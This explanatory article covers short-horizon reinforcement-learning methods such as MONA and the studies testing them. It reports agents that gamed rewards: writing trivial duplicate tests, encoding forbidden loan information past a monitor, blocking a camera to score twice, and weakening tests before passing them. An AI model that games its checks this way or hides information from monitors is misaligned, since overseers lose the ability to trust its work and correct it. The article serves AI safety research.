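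A rubric changes the source of the reward but not its horizon. Developers can apply one to a finished project or to a single action. For the restaurant-booking assistant, a criterion such as "asks for any detail that the booking needs" would have given the clarifying question a high mark at once. Raters would no longer have to foresee the value of such a question for each reply, because the person who wrote the criterion would already have done so.

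### An experiment that would isolate the horizon

To measure what the horizon itself contributes, a researcher would have to hold the source and the compute fixed. Software repair would suit such an experiment, because hidden tests give a definite result and each command an agent runs is a natural step. The researcher would train three copies of the same model on the same tasks:

| Version | Reward | What each reward reinforces |
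|---|---|---|
| **One-step** | A rating of each command, given before its later effects are visible | That command only |
| **Long-horizon ratings** | The same kind of rating | That command and all earlier ones |
| **Outcome** | Whether the hidden tests pass at the end | Every command |

Comparing the one-step and long-horizon versions would show the effect of the horizon, because the same raters judge both. The effect of replacing ratings with a check would show up in the gap between the long-horizon and outcome versions. Comparing R1 with V3 mixes the effect of the check with several others and shows little about the effect of the horizon.

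Some precautions follow from the earlier experiments. Each copy should practise on its own attempts, because that accounted for about half of REFUEL's gain. The ratings should be relative to a typical action in the same situation, or the long-horizon version could raise its total simply by running more commands. All three copies need the same number of attempts and the same token limit. The researcher should compare them at several training budgets, because outcome rewards are noisy at first, which could make the ratings look better in a short experiment.

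The researcher could check the experiment by varying the size of a step, collecting one rating per command, then one per ten commands, then one for the whole repair. When the whole repair is one step, there are no earlier steps to reinforce, so the one-step and long-horizon versions are identical, and any gap between them would be due to chance or a fault in the set-up.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If one version repairs 60% of programs and another 65%, each needs about 750 test tasks for the difference to be twice its standard error. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each version would need several runs. Millions of human ratings would cost too much, so a language model would have to do most of the rating, and people would rate a sample to check how closely the model's ratings match theirs.

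## What happens when the training horizon is shortened on purpose?

Shortening the horizon can make an agent better at its intended task if a longer horizon would mostly teach it to exploit a faulty reward. If the reward is sound, the agent may or may not lose capability, depending largely on how easily it can undo its early mistakes. Most of the direct evidence comes from MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which researchers at Google DeepMind tested on small tasks whose rewards they had deliberately left exploitable.

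### The same ratings over two horizons

MONA trains each action on a single number:

reward for the action = immediate reward + approval

The overseer's approval reflects a prediction of how an action will affect the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer make this prediction in almost any way that doesn't involve observing the action's results. The overseer can apply written rules, use a reward model trained on people's preferences, or ask the agent to explain its choice, although an explanation also gives the agent a chance to persuade the overseer. The rule excludes the simulated completions that developers use to label steps in mathematics, because those labels depend on how the completions turn out.

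Farquhar and colleagues prove, from a diagram showing which quantities affect which, that these conditions remove the incentive to influence later situations or ratings.

The main MONA experiments hold the ratings fixed and change only the horizon, as in the software-repair experiment proposed earlier. Agents trained with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning were rewarded by the same rule at every step.

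### An agent that sets its own tests

In the programming task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and wrote code to pass those tests. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The code earned a reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues measured real success with a separate set of good tests not used in training.

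Suppose the agent can write ten varied tests or the same easy test ten times, and the rater finds both sets correct. The agent may then favor repeating the easy test.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | What reinforces the tests under MONA | What reinforces them in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten varied tests** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **One easy test, ten times** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

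Ordinary training favours the repeated test because it makes the next step easier. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

The real agents behaved much like this. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained the ordinary way was asked to write code that returns a sorted list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out Python's sorting function also made the code eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents received less measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

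This is good evidence that a shorter horizon can improve real performance, but weaker evidence that one-step training can teach new skills. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. Some of the agents' improvement probably came from learning to ignore that instruction.

The rating also had an obvious gap. MONA didn't reward good coverage, so the MONA agent was mostly keeping a sensible habit that ordinary training destroyed. If the rater had marked down repeated tests, that would have removed this particular incentive for both agents, and ordinary training might then have performed better than MONA.

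Both agents could still have cheated within a single step by writing code that listed the expected answer to each test, but because of the length penalty, this would not have increased their total reward.

### A score the agent wasn't meant to reach

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The designers wanted it to ignore one fact about the applicant, even though using that fact would raise its score. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one cost 1. The permitted information pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time, so the best score without the forbidden fact was

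0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The agents trained the ordinary way scored higher because they learned to include the forbidden information in the summary without triggering an automatic monitor. When the researchers changed only that information in each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

MONA lowered the agent's measured reward, but by the designers' standards it took away almost no capability, because the missing reward came from breaking a rule. A developer who saw only the measured reward would conclude that the agent had lost some capability. The MONA agents had also learned something useful, since an untrained copy of the model that made decisions from their summaries earned only about half as much reward as they did.

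But in both language-model tasks, the researchers had built a flaw into the reward that only a model trained with a longer horizon would learn to exploit. The results show that a shorter horizon can help when the reward has such a flaw, but not how much capability is lost when the reward is sound. Each attempt also had just two steps, so the approval had to replace only one later reward.

### When the horizon is too short or too long

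A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used more steps and let the researchers vary the horizon. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes towards a hole, earning 1 for each box that falls in and losing 0.01 per move. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box falling in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But it can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

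As an invented example, suppose the honest route takes six moves and the trick fifteen. The honest route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the trick 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. Without any approval, an agent that looks fewer than six moves ahead sees only penalties and has no reason to approach the hole. If it looks six to fourteen moves ahead, it sees the honest reward but not the whole trick. If it looks fifteen or more moves ahead, the trick looks best.

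Approval can guide the agent when its horizon is too short to reach the hole. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the value of each position for an agent that always behaves as intended, and used those values as perfect foresight. They then added random noise to simulate a worse overseer. The general pattern was as follows:

| Foresight in the approval | One-step horizon | Intermediate horizon | Long horizon |
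|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour, then more reward hacking as the horizon grows | Reward hacking |
| **Very noisy** | Frequent failure | Intended behaviour at a well-chosen horizon | Reward hacking |
| **None** | Failure | Intended behaviour at a well-chosen horizon | Reward hacking |

Noise does so much damage at a one-step horizon because most single moves change the value very little. In the invented example, a move towards the hole leaves the agent five moves away, with a value of 0.95, and a move away from it leaves the agent seven moves away, with a value of 0.93. If each forecast has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the move away looks better 44% of the time. An agent that looks six moves ahead can see the reward of 1 directly, and that reward is much larger than the noise.

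Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without reward hacking, because they knew what the trick was and could count how often the agent used it. A developer who doesn't know the trick would have to guess which horizon is safe.

The range of safe horizons also depends on the task. In a version with four boxes, the more boxes the agent needed to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be before reward hacking appeared. Larger grids made both the honest route and the trick longer, so the agent needed a longer horizon for either. Very noisy approval led to more reward hacking than no approval at all, so approval based on poor foresight can reduce safety as well as capability.

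The contrast between one-step and full-horizon training also held when a neural network trained by PPO replaced exact planning. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while MONA with perfect foresight learned to push in a single box. MONA also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera, in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent.

### What happens when the overseer has to learn

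Perfect foresight came from solving the grid exactly, which nobody can do for most real tasks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this foresight with approval learned from recorded attempts. One model predicted the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it would lead to reward hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would get 0.5.

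| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | 7.7% | 91.5% | About 1 million |
| **MONA with exact approval** | 99.9% | 0% | About 1 million |
| **MONA with the best learned approval** | 11.9% | 0% | 1,536 |

The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% doesn't show how much learned approval reduces performance. The first two rows are results the original project released, while Heath trained the agents with learned approval for only 768 to 3,072 steps. An attempt can last 50 moves, so 1,536 steps is about 31 full-length attempts. An agent with perfect approval might also have failed most of the time after so little training.

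The 11.9% figure is also uncertain because Heath ran most settings only once and reported the best result, which may have been partly lucky. The absence of reward hacking is equally weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. Heath acknowledges that the training was short and that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

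To measure the loss in capability, a researcher would have to train agents with exact and learned approval for the same number of steps, repeat each run several times, and continue until the results stopped changing. The gap might close, or the agents with learned approval might eventually discover the trick.

### Short horizons in more realistic agents

Later work on language-model agents has tested the effect of a short horizon separately from that of the overseer's foresight. The most favourable result comes from *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write a program, see one test the program failed, and try again. Each program received an immediate reward equal to the share of hidden tests it passed, and that reward reinforced only that program.

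The researchers had a reference model make up to three attempts at each problem. They then cut these records into unfinished conversations and trained the model to write only the next program. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, this raised the success rate of Qwen3 8B by 6.2 points to 38.5% and that of another 8-billion-parameter model by 9.0 points to 31.7%. Both models did at least as well as models trained with two multi-turn methods. They also kept improving over up to eight attempts, though they had trained on at most three.

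Shortening the horizon did not hurt performance here because a bad program does little lasting damage. If the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests, the agent loses 0.6 at that step compared with a perfect program, but it can then discard the program and write a perfect one. The argument for this property, called one-step recoverability, comes from *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), an earlier project on the same kind of task. Formally, the optimal advantage of every action lies between −1 and 0, so a single mistake can lose the agent at most one step's full reward.

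Many agents can't recover so easily. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't restore it by writing a better command next time. One-step training would also give no credit to a program written only to diagnose earlier failures, unless that program itself passed more tests. Models trained with the multi-turn methods could have learned to write such programs, but this opportunity gave them no measurable advantage.

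The reward in this experiment came from running each program, not from human approval, so nobody had to predict the program's quality. The result supports one-step training when each step has its own reliable score.

An agent that operates screens did worse when its training ignored future rewards. *UI-S1* (2025) compared discount factors (γ) of 0 and 0.5 in six otherwise identical pairs of settings. The agent completed 10.2% to 12.5% of tasks when γ was 0, and 13.8% to 14.6% when it was 0.5. On average, ignoring future rewards reduced the completion rate from 14.2% to 11.4%, or by about a fifth.

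This is the most direct evidence here that setting γ to 0 makes a realistic agent less capable, but the test used only 1,000 training examples and one pass through them. Chen and colleagues describe UI-S1 as relying on a stronger expert to guide individual steps, so its rewards may already have reflected some foresight. If so, that foresight wasn't enough to make up for the shorter horizon. The loss might have been smaller if an overseer had rated each action for its long-run value.

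At a γ of 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for only an eighth of its size. Most of the benefit in UI-S1 therefore probably came from the next few steps. Changes among longer horizons also had modest effects in *Back to the Definition* (2026), which trained agents on the household text game and simulated shopping site used in earlier experiments:

| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward ten steps away | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
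|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 0.11 | 95.6% | 76.3% |
| **0.9** | 0.35 | 96.1% | 79.2% |
| **0.95** | 0.60 | 96.4% | 78.1% |
| **0.99** | 0.90 | 96.9% | 81.0% |

Reducing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 lowered performance by 1.3 points on household tasks and 4.7 on shopping tasks. At 0.8, some reward still reaches actions taken many steps earlier, so these figures can't show what would happen at 0.

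Discounting future rewards can also help. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Smaller values of the discount factor γ led it to use fewer guesses and move towards the best strategy of halving the remaining range each time. With γ at 0.9, a success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the start, while one on the twelfth is worth 0.31. With no discount, both are worth 1, so finishing sooner earns no extra reward.

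That benefit would disappear if γ were 0 and the agent were rewarded only for the right answer. Guessing 25 first and guessing 1 first each have a 2% chance of being right, so one-step training would not favor 25. Approval is supposed to prevent this kind of loss. A rater who knows the strategy would rate 25 much higher because it rules out about half the numbers.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment in which a longer horizon made no difference. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them. Over the whole series, they could have taken turns winning for a penny. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes tried to coordinate, but they ended up bidding to their limits, just like agents trained on one auction at a time. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the training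 set-up. If training can't make use of a longer horizon, shortening the horizon doesn't reduce what the agents can do.

### Looking a few steps further

A developer who finds one-step training too costly can let rewards travel a limited distance. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. The agent learns to maximise

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹrₜ₊ᴹ + approval of the action after that

Here r is the immediate reward, excluding approval. If M is 0, only the present reward and one approval remain, which is essentially one-step training. (The researchers number horizons from 1 in the Camera Dropbox results.) As M grows, the agent relies more on real rewards and less on the overseer's forecast. In the earlier theory, optimising ten steps instead of one cut the worst-case loss from an inaccurate forecast by about nine-tenths.

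Suppose a coding agent adds a print statement to show a variable's value, runs the program, and fixes a bug two commands later. If the horizon M is 2, the reward for the fix also reinforces adding the print statement, so the overseer doesn't need to foresee how useful it will be. But if the agent weakens a test and passes it two commands later, the reward for passing reinforces the weakening in the same way. Any horizon long enough to teach the useful sequence can also teach the bad one, unless the bad one takes more steps.

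M-step myopia has a definite cutoff, unlike a low discount factor. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.1% of its value, so a very large reward could still influence the agent. With a fixed horizon, rewards beyond the limit don't enter the objective. They can still have an indirect effect when M is greater than 1, because they shape how the agent will act at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards within the present horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than ordinary training but say that its effects are hard to predict.

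Nor does a longer horizon always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a one-step agent earns 91, the best possible total, while a two-step agent earns −91. The following rewards would produce those totals:

| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| **B** | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The one-step agent chooses A because 1 is more than −1. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and chooses B. A three-step agent would choose A again. In practice, the researchers expect longer horizons to help more often than not, as they usually did in Camera Dropbox.

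The Camera Dropbox experiment may be an imperfect test of the formula. The paper describes adding approval to the reward at every step before planning over M steps, while the formula counts approval only once, at the end. Adding it at every step would count the same future several times, much as adding up human ratings does. The general trade-off should still hold, but the agent's behaviour might have changed at different horizons if approval had been counted only once.

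### Making each step larger

The developer can instead keep one-step training and enlarge the step. The overseer might rate ten commands together instead of separately. The printed line and the bug fix would then belong to the same step, and their shared rating would reinforce both. Chen and colleagues' coding agents benefited in this way because each step was a complete program with the reasoning behind it, so training could reinforce thousands of useful small choices.

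As with a longer horizon, the agent could weaken a test with its third command and pass it with its tenth. But here the overseer judges all ten commands together and may notice the connection between those two. An overseer who rates each command separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

How much the overseer notices depends on what happens within the step. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a sequence in which the agent reacts to its environment is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length. Ten commands fixed in advance follow one path. If the agent instead chooses each command after seeing the previous result, and each of the first nine commands has two possible results, the overseer has 512 possible paths to consider beforehand.

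Safety also limits the length of a step, which must be too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. This may allow quite long steps for a weak agent. Farquhar and colleagues say the limit could be severe for a system much more capable than people, and nobody knows where it would be.

### Six ways to form approval

The remaining option is to improve the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Each gives the agent more freedom to learn than the one before, but makes the approval depend more on what the agent's actions achieve.

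| What the overseer does | What the agent can learn | What the agent gains by manipulating |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts how they would finish the task themselves** | First steps that the overseer could follow up | A higher rating for making this action look good |
| **Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues** | Plans that the overseer understands but couldn't carry out | The same, with more scope for plans that only sound good |
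| **Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team** | Plans whose value only the predictor can see | Approval for tricks that the predictor expects to earn a high reward |
| **Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality** | Steps whose value becomes clear only when the overseer continues | Approval for steering the overseer into completing a trick |
| **Has the AI finish the task in a simulator** | Almost anything that works in the simulator | Approval for any trick that works in the simulator |
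| **Plays out the real task and passes back the final reward** | Everything that outcome training can teach | Everything it could gain under outcome training |

In their main language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had the overseer predict how useful an action would be if the agent continued, an approach they recommend for many cases. Such an overseer can approve a technique for speeding up a slow database without having used it.

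Another experiment on the loan task tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that stayed fixed during training made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still covered only one step, and the agent had no reason to cooperate with its future self. Even so, it soon learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use the forbidden information.

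The experiment shows that a one-step horizon gives little protection if the approval itself reflects the outcome. Replacing the agent with a trusted person wouldn't necessarily help. The summaries influenced the frozen model even though it wasn't trying to break the rule, and a human overseer who finished the task could make the same mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues make a similar objection to the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used to train shopping assistants. They accept that showing raters the consequences can reduce flattery within a single step. But they think that rating actions in advance, and dealing with flattery by other means such as giving the overseer more help, would be safer for future, highly capable systems.

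The shopping assistants deceived customers about facts that the outcome then revealed, so hindsight removed the benefit of deceiving them. In the loan task, the outcome score itself rewarded breaking the rule, so basing approval on that score restored the incentive to break it. Hindsight therefore recovers capability safely only to the extent that people can trust the result they are shown.

Much current work on training agents falls near the outcome-dependent end of the list. *The Horizon Gap* calls feedback on individual steps and credit assignment the field's central technical problem. *ProCredit* (2026) addresses this by running a task's final checks on the intermediate states the agent reaches during training. If an action raises the share of checks passed from two-fifths to three-fifths, that action gets credit for the progress.

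On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, this method completed more tasks than the alternatives at all three model sizes, including tasks with apps the agents hadn't seen in training. The method needed no forecasts because its checks read the actual state of the apps, which is also why MONA's rule excludes such feedback. The rule gives up useful information for little benefit if the checks are sound and the agent can't tamper with them. But if an agent can satisfy a check without doing the work, crediting each newly passed check will teach it to do so sooner.

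### When its designers would use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward, and the possible harm was limited. The loss of good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen could therefore easily outweigh MONA's benefits. They recommended better monitoring first, and presented MONA as something to study before much more capable systems made it necessary.

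They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can select for behaviour the monitor misses, much as a weak dose of antibiotics can select for resistant bacteria. The developer may then prefer an agent with a lower score, which in the loan task was also the best score an agent could honestly earn.
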